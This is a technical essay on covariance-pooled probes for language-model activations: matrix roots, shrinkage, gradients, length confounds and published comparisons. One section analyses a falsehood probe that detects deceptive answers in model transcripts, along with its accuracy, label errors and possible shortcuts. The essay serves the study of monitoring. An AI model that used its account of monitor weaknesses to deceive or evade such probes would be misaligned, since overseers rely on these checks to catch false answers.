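The square root of a singular covariance matrix needs no added constant, because the root of a zero eigenvalue is zero. But the matrix root still depends on the number of tokens. If the covariance matrix has trace 1 and its r nonzero eigenvalues are equal, each eigenvalue is 1/r, each root is 1/√r, and the roots add up to √r. With centring, r is 19 for a text of 20 tokens and 59 for a text of 60, so the trace of the matrix root is about 4.4 for the shorter text and 7.7 for the longer one.

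Shrinkage reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. The table uses these equal eigenvalues at k = 64, and a shrinkage weight of 0.1 where it mentions shrinkage:

| Trace of | 20 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 1 | 1 |
| Root | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Root after shrinkage | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Logarithm after adding 0.00001 | −574 | −298 |
| Logarithm after shrinkage | −348 | −273 |

A linear probe on the root can compute the root's trace, so it can learn text length even when every covariance has the same trace. Dividing the root by its trace doesn't solve this. The squared Frobenius norm of the root equals the trace of the covariance, so it is 1 for both texts before the division, but 1/19 for the shorter text and 1/59 for the longer one afterward.

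Equal eigenvalues across all available directions are close to the worst case. If the projected activations vary equally along only ten directions, the trace of the square root is only about 6% higher for 60 independent tokens than for 20, because both texts are long enough to span all ten. The effect of text length therefore depends on the participation ratio within texts here too.

The root also mixes information between entries. In the motif example, the second moments of the two sequences have the same diagonal and differ only in the off-diagonal entry. Their roots are

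[0.41, 0.41; 0.41, 0.41] and [0.58, 0; 0, 0.58]

so now the diagonals differ as well. A probe on the root could separate these sequences using only the diagonal, and a researcher who interpreted its weights might wrongly conclude that one feature was stronger in the second sequence.

### Roots without an eigendecomposition

An eigendecomposition gives the root directly, but graphics processors ran it slowly when these methods were developed. Li, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Faster Training of Global Covariance Pooling Networks*, replaced it with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication:

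1. Divide the covariance by its trace to get A. Set Y = A and Z = I.
2. Compute B = (3I − ZY)/2, then replace Y by YB and Z by BZ. Repeat this step a few times.
3. Multiply Y by the square root of the original trace.

Y approaches the square root of A, and Z approaches the inverse square root of A. The last step restores the scale, and a 50-layer network failed to train without it.

The standard convergence condition requires every eigenvalue of A to lie strictly between 0 and 2. Dividing by the trace guarantees this for an invertible covariance but not for a singular one, which has a zero eigenvalue. The iteration still works for Y in exact arithmetic because it acts on each eigenvalue separately, so positive eigenvalues converge to their roots and zeros stay at zero. Running it for too long is risky, though, because rounding can make an eigenvalue slightly negative. An eigenvalue of −0.00000001,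 for example, grows at each step and diverges after a little over 20.

Five steps are usually safe, but they give only an approximate root. The result is within 3% of the true root for an eigenvalue of 1/19, but for an eigenvalue of 0.001 it is about 0.0075 instead of 0.032. The approximate root therefore boosts weak directions much less than the exact root would.

Approximating the root did no harm in image networks. With AlexNet, five steps gave an error of 38.45%, compared with 38.51% for the exact root, and the error of a 50-layer network fell from 22.73% to 22.14%. These scores are also dated now. Li and colleagues conjecture that the approximate root is a more robust covariance estimator, but they leave the question open. *Why Approximate Matrix Square Root Outperforms Accurate SVD in Global Covariance Pooling?* (2021) later took it up.

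### Gradients when eigenvalues repeat

Training a learned projection requires the gradient of the matrix square root. The usual formula for differentiating through an eigendecomposition contains the factor 1/(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ) for every pair of eigenvalues. With 45 zero eigenvalues, 990 pairs cause a division by zero. Mukuta, Machida and Harada (2019), in *Compact Approximation for Polynomial of Covariance Feature*, explain that the eigenvectors aren't unique when eigenvalues coincide, so their derivatives don't exist. Adding a constant to the diagonal doesn't help because it raises every eigenvalue by the same amount. In practice, rounding may separate the equal eigenvalues slightly, and the computed gradient then depends on ratios of rounding errors.

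This problem comes from the route through the eigenvectors. The root itself has a well-behaved derivative if all eigenvalues are positive. Writing Q for the root and differentiating Q² = S gives

Q dQ + dQ Q = dS

which is an example of a Lyapunov equation. In the coordinates of the eigenvectors, its solution is

dQᵢⱼ = dSᵢⱼ/(√ℓᵢ + √ℓⱼ)

The denominator is now a sum, so equal eigenvalues cause no trouble, but small eigenvalues can still make the factor multiplying dSᵢⱼ large. For k = 64 and a trace of 1, shrinkage with a weight of 0.1 keeps this factor below 13. If we only add 0.00001 to the diagonal, it can reach 158, and the corresponding factor for the logarithm can reach 100,000.

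One can solve the Lyapunov equation directly or differentiate through the Newton–Schulz steps. Li and colleagues chose the second because it again needs only matrix multiplication.

### The root from the Gram matrix

When a text has fewer tokens than coordinates, it is easier to work with the scaled Gram matrix G = XX'/T, which is T by T. The root of the second moment is

S^½ = X'G^(−½)X/T

We can check this with the singular value decomposition X/√T = UDV'. Then G = UD²U', so its inverse square root is UD⁻¹U'. Substituting gives VDU'UD⁻¹U'UDV' = VDV', which is the square root of S = VD²V'. If G is singular, we invert only its nonzero eigenvalues.

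For 50 tokens at a width of 4,096, this means finding the root of the 50 by 50 matrix G, whereas an eigendecomposition of S takes on the order of 4,096³, or 69 billion, multiplications. If the tokens are linearly independent, G also lacks the 4,046 zero eigenvalues of S. Centring adds one zero eigenvalue to G, but this doesn't affect the result because the centred activations sum to zero.

The formula also shows that the root changes how tokens contribute to a score. A linear probe on the root with weight matrix A computes

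trace(A'S^½) = (1/T) Σₛ Σₜ (G^(−½))ₛₜ xₛ'Axₜ

so the score is a sum over pairs of tokens, with weights that depend on the whole text. A researcher can no longer find out exactly which tokens raised it by scoring each one separately.

Shrinkage fits into the same calculation. Let c be the amount that shrinkage adds to every eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue ℓ becomes (1 − λ)ℓ + c. Its root is √c plus ℓ times

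(1 − λ)/(√((1 − λ)ℓ + c) + √c)

We can apply this last function to the eigenvalues of G, replace G^(−½) with the result, and add √c times the identity. The function's denominator is positive even at ℓ = 0, so we don't have to invert anything.

### Combining roots with sketches

The square root has to be taken before sketching, but Mukuta and colleagues do both without forming the full matrix. They run Newton–Schulz on the Gram matrix and keep Z, which approximates its inverse square root. The square root of S is then approximately the sum of xₛxₜ' over all pairs of tokens, weighted by the entries of Z.

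Sketching every pair separately would take T² operations on sketches. But both sketches from the earlier section multiply one random linear map of xₛ by another of xₜ, so the sum over s can go inside. For Random Maclaurin the steps are:

1. Compute W₁x and W₂x for every token, where W₁ and W₂ hold the random signs.
2. For each token t, add up the vectors W₁xₛ with weights Zₛₜ.
3. Multiply the result entry by entry by W₂xₜ.
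4. Add over the tokens and rescale.

Tensor Sketch works the same way, using the Fourier transforms of the two count sketches. The inner product of two such sketches equals, on average, the inner product of the approximate roots. The random error has the same source as before, and stopping Newton–Schulz early adds a systematic error.

In image classification, Mukuta and colleagues' features with 8,192 numbers did about as well as full roots with about 32,000. On bird species with a 50-layer network, the Tensor Sketch version was 87.93% accurate, compared with 87.96% for full roots. On cars, the accuracies were 93.73% and 93.62%. These are also historical results from fine-tuned networks. More importantly, each image supplied 784 vectors of 256 coordinates, so the experiments don't test singular covariances. The earlier warning about weak signals in sketches still applies to short texts.

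### The order of steps in the early-fusion covariance probe

The early-fusion probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues uses the exact root. Take a 20-token exchange whose 64-dimensional covariance has a trace of 1 and 19 equal nonzero eigenvalues:

1. Centring leaves 19 eigenvalues of 0.053 and 45 zeros.
2. Shrinkage with a weight of 0.1 changes the eigenvalues to 0.049 and 0.0016.
3. Adding 0.00001 to the diagonal barely changes either value.
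4. The root, computed by eigendecomposition, gives 0.22 and 0.040.
5. The probe reads its 256 bilinear features from the resulting matrix.

These calculations run in 32-bit arithmetic, which has a relative precision of about 0.0000001. Rounding can therefore turn a zero eigenvalue into a small negative number, which has no real square root. Shrinking the covariance matrix before taking the square root prevents this, because it raises the eigenvalues in the empty directions to thousands of times the rounding error.

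Shrinkage leaves the 45 equal eigenvalues equal, so anyone who reimplements the probe and lets the software differentiate through the eigenvectors still has the gradient problem. The Lyapunov formula or a few Newton–Schulz steps would avoid it.

The length dependence probably matters less for Hollinsworth and colleagues' use of the probe than the table above suggests, because they often score a transcript twice, once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and take the difference. Both versions have about the same number of tokens, so most of the effect of length should cancel. The effect remains when a probe scores each text only once.

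### Riemannian Mean Pooling

Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, also use matrix logarithms to pool tokens, but their matrices describe how an encoder stretches the space around each token, not the covariance of token activations. They train a small encoder that maps each 768-dimensional activation from layer 9 of BERT to 64 dimensions. For each token, they compute the encoder's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. They then add a small constant to the diagonal of JJ' and invert the result.

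Each token therefore has its own 64 by 64 matrix, whose rank doesn't depend on the length of the text. Riemannian Mean Pooling combines these matrices into their Fréchet mean, the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to them. The distance uses the logarithms of relative eigenvalues, so for single positive numbers the Fréchet mean is the geometric mean. For example, it is 10 for 1 and 100, whose ordinary mean is 50.5. After rescaling, taking the logarithm of the Fréchet mean relative to the average training matrix gives 2,080 features for a logistic regression.

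Konior and colleagues tested the method on grammatical acceptability (CoLA), commonsense claims (CREAK) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The table gives the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one:

| Features | CoLA | CREAK | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of BERT activations | 0.731 | 0.646 | 0.591 |
| Mean of the trained encoder's outputs | 0.754 | 0.664 | 0.630 |
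| Riemannian pooling, random encoder | 0.760 | 0.667 | 0.615 |
| Riemannian pooling, trained encoder | 0.782 | 0.685 | 0.632 |
| Riemannian features, same classifier as the first row | 0.740 | 0.615 | 0.592 |

Konior and colleagues attribute most of the gain to geometric averaging, because a random encoder already beats the mean of BERT activations. But on RTE, an ordinary mean of the trained encoder's outputs does almost as well as the full method.

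The last row is a bigger problem. The main Riemannian results use a classifier that doesn't standardise each feature, while the baseline's classifier does. When both use the same standardised logistic regression, the gain falls to 0.009 on CoLA and 0.001 on RTE, and CREAK gets worse by 0.031. Konior and colleagues include this control to show that the number of features doesn't explain the gain, but it also suggests that much of the gain depends on how the classifier scales its inputs.

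On a fourth dataset, FEVER-Symmetric, the AUC rose from 0.425 to 0.507, which is about chance. Most of its claims have a near-identical twin with the opposite label, and cross-validation usually put one twin in the training set and the other in the test set. The baseline tended to give a test claim its twin's label, so its score fell below chance. The increase is therefore not evidence that the Riemannian features detect false claims.

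Konior and colleagues ran into singular matrices in a further experiment, which restricted the Jacobian to fewer directions. In 32-bit arithmetic, some eigenvalues were as low as −0.00000022, and all the variants performed equally well only because the added constant dominated the matrices. After they switched to 64-bit arithmetic for the inversion, keeping 16 random directions gave an AUC of 0.784 on CoLA, compared with 0.783 for the full method.

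## What published comparisons of pooled probes have found

Few comparisons of covariance probes on frozen models have been published, and most date from 2026. In these comparisons, covariance pooling usually does at least as well as mean pooling, but the probes often differ in other ways too. Older work on speech, images and document similarity adds some indirect evidence.

### Gains over mean pooling

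Goodfire compared covariance pooling with mean pooling on NTv3, a model that reads DNA. In one test, probes predicted the average level of 39 genomic tracks, which are measurements along the genome such as how accessible the DNA is. Covariance pooling improved R², the share of variance explained, by 52.9%. In the other test, probes predicted 763 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. For this test, Goodfire trained the bottleneck without labels and then froze it, and covariance pooling improved AUC by 8.4%.

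If these percentages are relative gains, an R² of 0.20 would rise to 0.31 and one of 0.50 to 0.76, while an AUC of 0.70 would rise to 0.76. Goodfire describes both tests as small-scale sanity checks. It argues that covariance pooling avoids the overfitting of attention-based pooling when labels are scarce, but both tests compare covariance pooling only with mean pooling.

Each track label is an average over positions. If the signal at each position were a linear function of that position's activation, a linear probe on the mean activation could predict the label exactly. The gain therefore suggests that the signal is nonlinear in the activations, which may be a simpler explanation than features that matter in combination. A quadratic score per token can partly capture this nonlinearity, but a small neural network that scores each position before averaging might do just as well.

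Self-supervised speech models turn a recording into a sequence of vectors, much as language models do with text. *Extracting speaker and emotion information from self-supervised speech models via channel-wise correlations* (Stafylakis, Mošner and colleagues, 2022) pooled these vectors by the correlation between each pair of coordinates, which is their centred covariance divided by both standard deviations. This worked better than mean pooling for recognising speakers and emotions. Combining the two helped further, which makes sense because correlations contain no information about the mean.

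A follow-up, *Speech-based emotion recognition with self-supervised models using attentive channel-wise correlations* (2022), reports that the earlier method also beat pooling by the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate. The squares of those standard deviations are the diagonal of the centred covariance, so differences in variance alone don't explain the gain. The number of features might explain it, because a vector of width d has d(d − 1)/2 correlations but only 2d means and standard deviations.

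In vision, *Tuning Pre-trained Model via Moment Probing* (2023) replaces the usual linear probe with one that combines predictions from the mean and the second moment, and reports that this works better than the mean alone. To avoid d² features, it splits the coordinates into several parts and computes products only between neighbouring parts. With 512 coordinates in four parts, each pair of neighbouring parts gives 128² = 16,384 products, compared with 262,144 for the full matrix. This leaves out products within a part and between parts that aren't neighbours, so the probe can miss a useful pair of coordinates because of where the split falls.

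### Discrimination and calibration in forecasting models

Sarfati and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of pooling methods on language models. They trained mean, attention and covariance probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an event-forecasting model, to predict whether each forecast would prove correct. An attention probe averages the activations, with weights that depend on how well each token matches a learned vector.

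They trained each of the three kinds of probe at all 36 layers and at seven points in the response, for 756 combinations. The points are the start and end of the model's reasoning, and 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the way through the response. Each probe pools the tokens up to its point, including the prompt. The training set has one forecast per question, and the test set has ten forecasts for each of 302 questions.

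The main measures are AUROC (also called AUC) and two measures of calibration. A probe is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies after grouping predictions by their predicted probability. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1.

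ECE can make an uninformative probe look good. About 37% of the model's forecasts are correct, so a probe that always outputs 0.37 has an ECE of about zero, although its Brier score is a poor 0.233. Sarfati and colleagues therefore use the Brier score in their full grids.

In these grids, AUROC peaks around layers 18 to 24 for all three kinds of probe. According to the main text, covariance probes match attention probes in AUROC and are far better calibrated, because attention probes are persistently overconfident. According to the appendix, covariance probes have the highest AUROC outright, with the best result at layer 21 at the end of the reasoning.

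The paper reports an AUROC of 0.756 for the layer-21 covariance probe and 0.747 for a layer-20 attention probe used in another experiment. With 302 questions and ten forecasts for each, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.01 if all the forecasts are independent and about 0.03 if the forecasts for each question always agree. Comparing probes on the same forecasts cancels some of this error, but a difference of 0.009 is still weak evidence that the covariance probe is better. Layer 21 also seems to have been chosen using the test set, which slightly favours the covariance probe.

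Reasoning seems to add little to AUROC here, since probes that read only the prompt already reach about 0.76. The probability the model states in its answer has an AUROC of 0.758, almost the same as the covariance probe's, but the probe is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability.

The better calibration of covariance probes may not come from second-order information. Sarfati and colleagues did not adjust the probes' probabilities after training. Dividing a probe's scores by a constant fitted on validation data often reduces overconfidence without changing AUROC. A fairer comparison would apply this correction to every probe, and the attention probes might then be almost as well calibrated as the covariance probes.

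The order of the probes changed on two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The paper highlights these results on 2,960 test forecasts:

| Model | Source of the probability | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Mean probe, layer 28 | 0.768 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Covariance probe, layer 26 | 0.790 | not given |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Model's stated probability | 0.669 | 0.287 |
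| GLM-4.5-Air | Attention probe, layer 18 | 0.783 | 0.102 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Linear probe, layer 24 | not given | 0.097 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Model's stated probability | 0.691 | 0.255 |

On GLM-4.7-Flash, the covariance probe had the highest AUROC, 0.022 above the mean probe. On GLM-4.5-Air, the paper selected an attention probe, and a linear probe had the lowest ECE. The calibration advantage of covariance probes on the first model therefore doesn't generalise to all three models. Every highlighted probe did much better than the model's stated probability, so the choice of pooling matters less here than using a probe instead of the stated probability.

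Training also differed between the probes. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the mean probe trained for up to 80 passes through the data in batches of 256, or about 3,700 updates. The attention and covariance probes trained for at most three passes in batches of 32, or about 1,100 updates. Some of the differences in their results may reflect training time instead of pooling.

Another problem is that GLM-4.7-Flash often drafts its answer in its reasoning, where a probe can detect it. Only 423 test forecasts had a usable stated probability and no drafted answer. On these, the mean probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher than the stated probability's (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). More reassuringly, probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance, and the length of the reasoning did not explain the result on GLM-4.5-Air.

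Sarfati and colleagues used probes that read only the last token before the final answer. On 580 responses to competition mathematics problems, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.894 on Qwen3-8B and 0.929 on a version with further training. The best alternative, which used the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens, reached 0.752 and 0.865. These results show that a probe can work well with a single well-chosen token, but they don't directly compare this approach with covariance pooling.

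### A falsehood probe with several advantages at once

Hollinsworth and colleagues report the highest scores for any covariance probe discussed here. They trained four kinds of falsehood probe on transcripts from 28 task families. The scores below come from their search for training settings, in which each probe trained for one pass through the transcripts. The 5,000 validation transcripts come from the same task families but share no source prompts with the training set.

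| Probe | Activations it reads | Parameters at width 4,096 | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One token, one layer | 4,097 | 0.925 | 0.9230 | 0.9688 |
| Two-layer network | One token, one layer | 1,049,089 | 0.956 | 0.9173 | 0.9823 |
| Covariance and mean | Final two turns, six layers | 3,178,881 | 0.997 | 0.9985 | 0.9978 |
| Small transformer | Final two turns, six layers | 7,347,969 | 0.998 | 0.9988 | 0.9985 |

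The last three columns give AUROC, with training settings chosen on Qwen3.5-397B. Separate tuning on Kimi K3 raised the two-layer network's score to 0.9456 and barely changed the others.

The covariance probe outperforms the single-token probes by a large margin on all three models, but it also reads more tokens, combines six layers and has a separate branch for the mean. The comparison doesn't include a version without the covariance branch, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from covariance pooling.

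The single-token scores are also lower than they could be. Each is an average over six probes, one per layer, so weak layers lower it. The learning rate was probably too low as well. The linear probe's validation loss fell from 0.620 to 0.339 as the learning rate rose to the highest value in the search, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say that even higher rates would probably have reduced it further.

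The task itself may favour nonlinear probes. Most transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". "No" is false if the first answer was honest, and "Yes" is false if it was deceptive. Let a be 1 for an honest first answer and −1 for a deceptive one, and let y be 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". The final answer is false exactly when ay = −1.

Given only a and y, a linear probe would do no better than chance on a balanced set of these cases, while a quadratic probe could solve all of them using the product. The linear probes reach 0.92 or more, so the models must already represent much of the answer's truth directly. A two-layer network can also approximate the product if both a and y are readable at the last token, so its lower score suggests that the extra tokens, the combined layers or better training also matter.

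The AUROC gap between the covariance probe and the transformer is too small to show which is better. On Qwen3.5-397B it is 0.001, and each score has a standard error of about 0.0008. The transformer had a lower validation loss on all three models (0.049 compared with 0.066 on Qwen3.5-397B), so it probably fits these data slightly better.

Both scores, 0.997 and 0.998, are suspiciously high given the errors in the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. If these errors were random and equally common in both classes, even a perfect detector of falsehoods would have an expected AUROC of only 0.993. The higher scores suggest that the true error rate is lower, or that the errors follow patterns the probes learned, in which case some of the performance comes from predicting the dataset's mistakes.

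### Why the mean is often enough for text embeddings

To measure what mean pooling loses, Hara and colleagues compare two texts at a time. They first divide each text's activations by the length of their mean, so that both means have length 1. With means m₁ and m₂ and centred covariances C₁ and C₂, the score is

(1 − a)b

where

a = |m₁ − m₂|²/4

b = [tr(C₁) + tr(C₂) − 2tr((C₁^½C₂C₁^½)^½)]/4

The expression in brackets is the squared Bures–Wasserstein distance between the covariances. If C₁ and C₂ have the same eigenvectors, it is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of their eigenvalues.

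For example, suppose two texts have the same mean, and each varies along one direction with variance 0.8. If the two directions are perpendicular, a is 0 and b is 0.4, so the score is 0.4, about the average for BERT. If the means are perpendicular too, a is 0.5 and the score falls to 0.2. If the means are the same and the directions are perpendicular, but each variance is 0.04, the score is 0.02, about the average for the fine-tuned encoder GTE-base.

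The last case illustrates the concentration described earlier, which keeps b small because b is at most a quarter of the two texts' total variance. For activations of equal length, the total variance relative to the squared length of the mean is

(T − 1)(1 − c)/(1 + (T − 1)c)

where c is the average cosine between different tokens. With 50 tokens, this is 1.9 if c is 1/3 but only 0.11 if c is 0.9.

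Hara and colleagues trace this concentration to the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to the output of its attention step. Attention makes tokens more alike by mixing information between them, and does so to a similar extent in BERT and GTE-base. But GTE-base's input has much less spread relative to the mean of the sum, so adding it back doesn't undo the mixing. Why contrastive fine-tuning leads to this is still unknown.

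The fine-tuned encoders also mostly scored lower than the models they came from on other data. On passages from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web text, BERT scored 0.491 and GTE-base 0.025, but two of the eight fine-tuned encoders scored higher than their original models. On queries paired with passages that look relevant but aren't, all eight scored lower.

Models with lower scores also tended to do better on MTEB, a benchmark of 41 text-embedding tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.678 across 12 models. Contrastive fine-tuning changes both the score and the benchmark results, and four of the models didn't have it, so the correlation doesn't show that a low score causes good performance.

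A low score is also weaker evidence against covariance probes than it may seem. The score measures the size of the second-order differences, which matters when a search system compares vectors directly, but size is different from information. If fine-tuning shrank every deviation from the mean by a factor of ten, the centred covariance would be 100 times smaller and still contain the same information. As with shrinkage, a linear probe without a weight penalty could compensate by making its weights 100 times larger.

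High scores can be misleading for short texts because covariances estimated from few tokens are noisy. Suppose two texts have 25 independent tokens each, all drawn from the same distribution with equal variance in all 768 directions. Their sample covariances lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so b is about 85% of its upper bound even though the true covariances are identical. Real activations vary along fewer directions, which reduces the effect, but some of BERT's high score may still reflect the small number of tokens rather than real differences between texts.

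If BERT's high score meant that mean pooling loses useful information, second-order pooling should help most before fine-tuning. Lagus and colleagues tested similarity measures both before and after fine-tuning. Their second-order measure is the inner product of two texts' uncentred second moments, divided by both norms. The table shows the correlation with human ratings for sentence similarity and accuracy for the other tasks:

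| Task and model | Mean, before | Second-order, before | Mean, after | Second-order, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, BERT | 0.593 | 0.596 | 0.878 | 0.883 |
| Sentences, TinyBERT | 0.694 | 0.693 | 0.782 | 0.798 |
| Sentences, RoBERTa | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.886 | 0.887 |
| Finnish news, FinBERT | 0.499 | 0.325 | 0.626 | 0.663 |
| Patents, TinyBERT | 0.553 | 0.606 | 0.885 | 0.901 |

Before fine-tuning, the second-order measure made almost no difference on sentences, helped on patents and did much worse on news. A trained probe might do better, because it can give little weight to directions that are strong in every text and would otherwise dominate the similarity. These results don't support the idea that the mean of an untuned encoder generally leaves out a lot of useful information.

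After fine-tuning, the second-order measure was ahead on every task. Lagus and colleagues describe the gain on sentences as below 1%, but for TinyBERT it is 0.015, or about 2%. The gains on documents are less certain than they appear in the table. The news task, which is to match the two halves of an article, has 1,500 test examples, so the gain of 3.7 percentage points is about two standard errors if the two results are independent. The patent task is to decide which of two earlier patents is the more serious obstacle to a new one. It has 1,000 test documents, and its gain of 1.6 points is about one standard error.

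These fine-tuned results also differ from a probe comparison because Lagus and colleagues trained the encoder separately for each measure, so it could adapt to the pooling. They found that this adaptation mattered when they kept only the five strongest directions of each text. On news, accuracy was 0.644 when they trained with this reduction and 0.591 when they applied it only after training. On patents, even training with the reduction gave only 0.879, slightly below mean pooling.

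### No test of sequence length alone

None of these studies varies the number of tokens while keeping everything else fixed. Sarfati and colleagues come closest, because their seven reading points give spans of different lengths from the same response. But a longer span also contains more of the model's reasoning, so a better score at a later point could come from either the larger number of tokens or the additional reasoning.

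Their spans are also too long to test the effect of having few tokens. Even the shortest spans, the prompts, average 2,894 tokens in the main test set, or about 45 for each of the covariance probe's 64 dimensions. If the tokens were independent and Gaussian, the relative squared error of the projected second moment would be at most 65/2,894, or about 0.02. If correlation cut the effective sample size to a tenth, this bound would rise to about 0.2.

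Another of their test sets has sports questions, with prompts averaging only 610 tokens. The covariance probe's ECE was 0.064 there, compared with 0.044 on the main test set. These prompts are shorter because they contain no news articles, and their topics also differ, so the increase can't be attributed to length.

Lagus and colleagues expected second-order measures to help more on long documents than on sentences, and after fine-tuning the gains were mostly larger on documents. But the two settings use different tasks and performance measures, and some of the models differ too. On TinyBERT, the only model used in both, the gain was about 0.015 for sentences and 0.016 for patents.

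Goodfire designed covariance pooling for genes, which range from hundreds to millions of nucleotides, so short sequences were not its main concern. The covariance probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues is the only one here that often has fewer tokens than projected dimensions. Its high scores show that a probe with a covariance branch can work on such short spans, but the covariance itself may add little there, because the mean branch works even with a single token and could supply most of the signal.

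## Running a probe comparison that estimation choices do not distort

Published comparisons of covariance and mean probes often change several things at once, so it is hard to tell why one probe performs better. A new comparison can avoid this, but the claim and the dataset need to be settled before training, because better training can't fix a vague claim or a dataset in which one class has longer texts.

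### Decide what the comparison should show

"The covariance probe works" can mean three things, each of which needs its own comparison:

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The activations contain second-order information about the label | The mean with and without the centred covariance, using as many tokens and labels as possible |
| A probe can use this information with n labelled texts | The same two probes at that n, with penalties tuned at that n |
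| The covariance probe is the best choice in practice | Complete pipelines, including methods that need no activations |

If a study mixes up these claims, its experiment won't support its conclusion. For example, a failure with 500 texts doesn't show that the information is absent.

Theory alone can't settle the first claim. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) points out that the mean can't carry more information about a label than the full set of token activations, because it is computed from them. The same is true of the second moment, so the argument doesn't show which of the two summaries is more useful.

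The result for the third claim depends heavily on the baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to predict when a language model would fall for misleading shortcuts in physics questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier based on word counts, but only 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to the model's entropy, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The result also depends on the measure, since the probe had the lower Brier score but the entropy predictor had the lower calibration error.

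### Find out how much length predicts

If one class has longer texts, a probe can score well by detecting length. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that sentence vectors preserve length and that transformers tend to exploit it when it differs between classes. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studies how language models judge sources, a bare marketing claim has about 11 words and the version with a plausible method has about 40, so a probe trained to separate them could easily rely on length. Other versions differ from the plausible one only in an impossible statistic, so length would be little help in telling them apart from it.

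Statistics based on eigenvalues are especially sensitive to sequence length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested methods for detecting hallucinations, meaning fluent but false answers. Effective rank correlated with answer length at 0.763 for a Llama model and 0.803 for a Mistral model. Its average AUROC was 0.678 and 0.697, compared with 0.671 and 0.693 for the length of a single answer alone. EigenScore correlated with length even more strongly, but for a different reason. *INSIDE* (2024) defines it using the covariance across several sampled answers, so the number of tokens doesn't limit its rank.

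*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit et al., 2025) computed two statistics from the token Gram matrix: its log-determinant divided by the number of tokens, and the entropy of its scaled eigenvalues. On maths questions, repeating a response with inconsistent answers gave AUROCs of 0.00 for the log-determinant and 0.99 for the entropy. Cutting the response short gave 0.99 and 0.00. This reversal would be expected if both statistics mostly followed length, although repetition and truncation also change the content. It was weaker on history and counting questions.

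A classifier's use of length as a shortcut may only show up on new data. In *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a classifier was trained on fake articles that averaged 117 words and real ones that averaged 35. It then labelled almost everything as fake in a second dataset, where both classes averaged 160 to 170 words. The paper's evidence that length was the cause is this pattern of predictions, which fits a length rule well but doesn't rule out other differences between the datasets.

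### A null example with 20 and 60 tokens

Suppose the tokens in two classes come from the same distribution, but texts in one class have 20 tokens and texts in the other have 60. The tokens are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. After projection to 64 dimensions, four directions have variance 9 and the other 60 have variance 1, so the participation ratio is 24. Because both classes have the same token distribution, any real separation between them comes from length.

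The table gives the approximate AUROC that a linear probe can reach on each set of features:

| Features | What changes with length | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Only the amount of noise | 0.50 |
| Uncentred second moment | Only the amount and shape of the noise | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Centred covariance, divided by T | Average variance is 95% or 98% of the true value | 0.77 |
| Centred covariance, divided by T − 1 | Only the amount and shape of the noise | 0.50 to 0.52 |
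| Second moment with the best shrinkage weight for each length | The weight is 0.67 or 0.40 | Above 0.99 |
| Matrix root of the centred covariance | The trace is roughly 40 or 60 | 1.00 |

The rank of the centred covariance, 19 or 59, also separates the classes perfectly. Shrinkage separates them because it pulls the four strong variances towards the average of 1.5, to about 4 in the short texts and 6 in the long ones. The matrix root still separates the classes after shrinkage with a fixed weight of 0.1.

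Dividing by T − 1 removes the length effect only for independent tokens. If neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.8, the average measured variance is still about 68% of the true value at 20 tokens and 88% at 60.

Nonlinear probes on the mean can also leak text length. The squared norm of the mean averages 4.8 for the short texts and 1.6 for the long ones, so a small neural network applied to the mean can rank more than 99% of pairs correctly. Max pooling also leaks length, since the largest of 60 values tends to be higher than the largest of 20.

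The same test is easy to run on real activations. One can assign random labels to a set of long texts, keep 20 random tokens from each text in one class and 60 from each text in the other, and then train and test the whole pipeline. If its AUROC on new texts is clearly above 0.5, its output depends on the number of tokens kept.

### Remove the length difference

The first check is a baseline that uses only the sequence length T. Its inputs should include T, log T and 1/T, or an indicator for each range of lengths, because covariance features can depend on length in several ways. If this baseline does about as well as the covariance probe, the probe's score is not evidence of second-order information.

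The best remedy is to match lengths by keeping equal numbers of texts from each class within each narrow range of lengths. The dataset of Hollinsworth and colleagues has equal numbers of true and false statements and also controls for length and the number of messages. Matching discards some texts and narrows the question. If false answers really do tend to be longer, a practical detector could legitimately use length, but the matched comparison won't measure that advantage.

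Random token subsampling runs the model on each full text, then keeps the same number of randomly chosen activations from each. This equalises the maximum rank but not the effective sample size. If neighbouring activations have a correlation of 0.8, all 20 tokens of a short text are equivalent to about 5 independent ones for estimating the second moment, while 20 random tokens from a 60-token text are equivalent to nearly 10 because they are further apart. Taking 20 consecutive tokens from the same positions in every text avoids this difference but covers a smaller part of the long texts.

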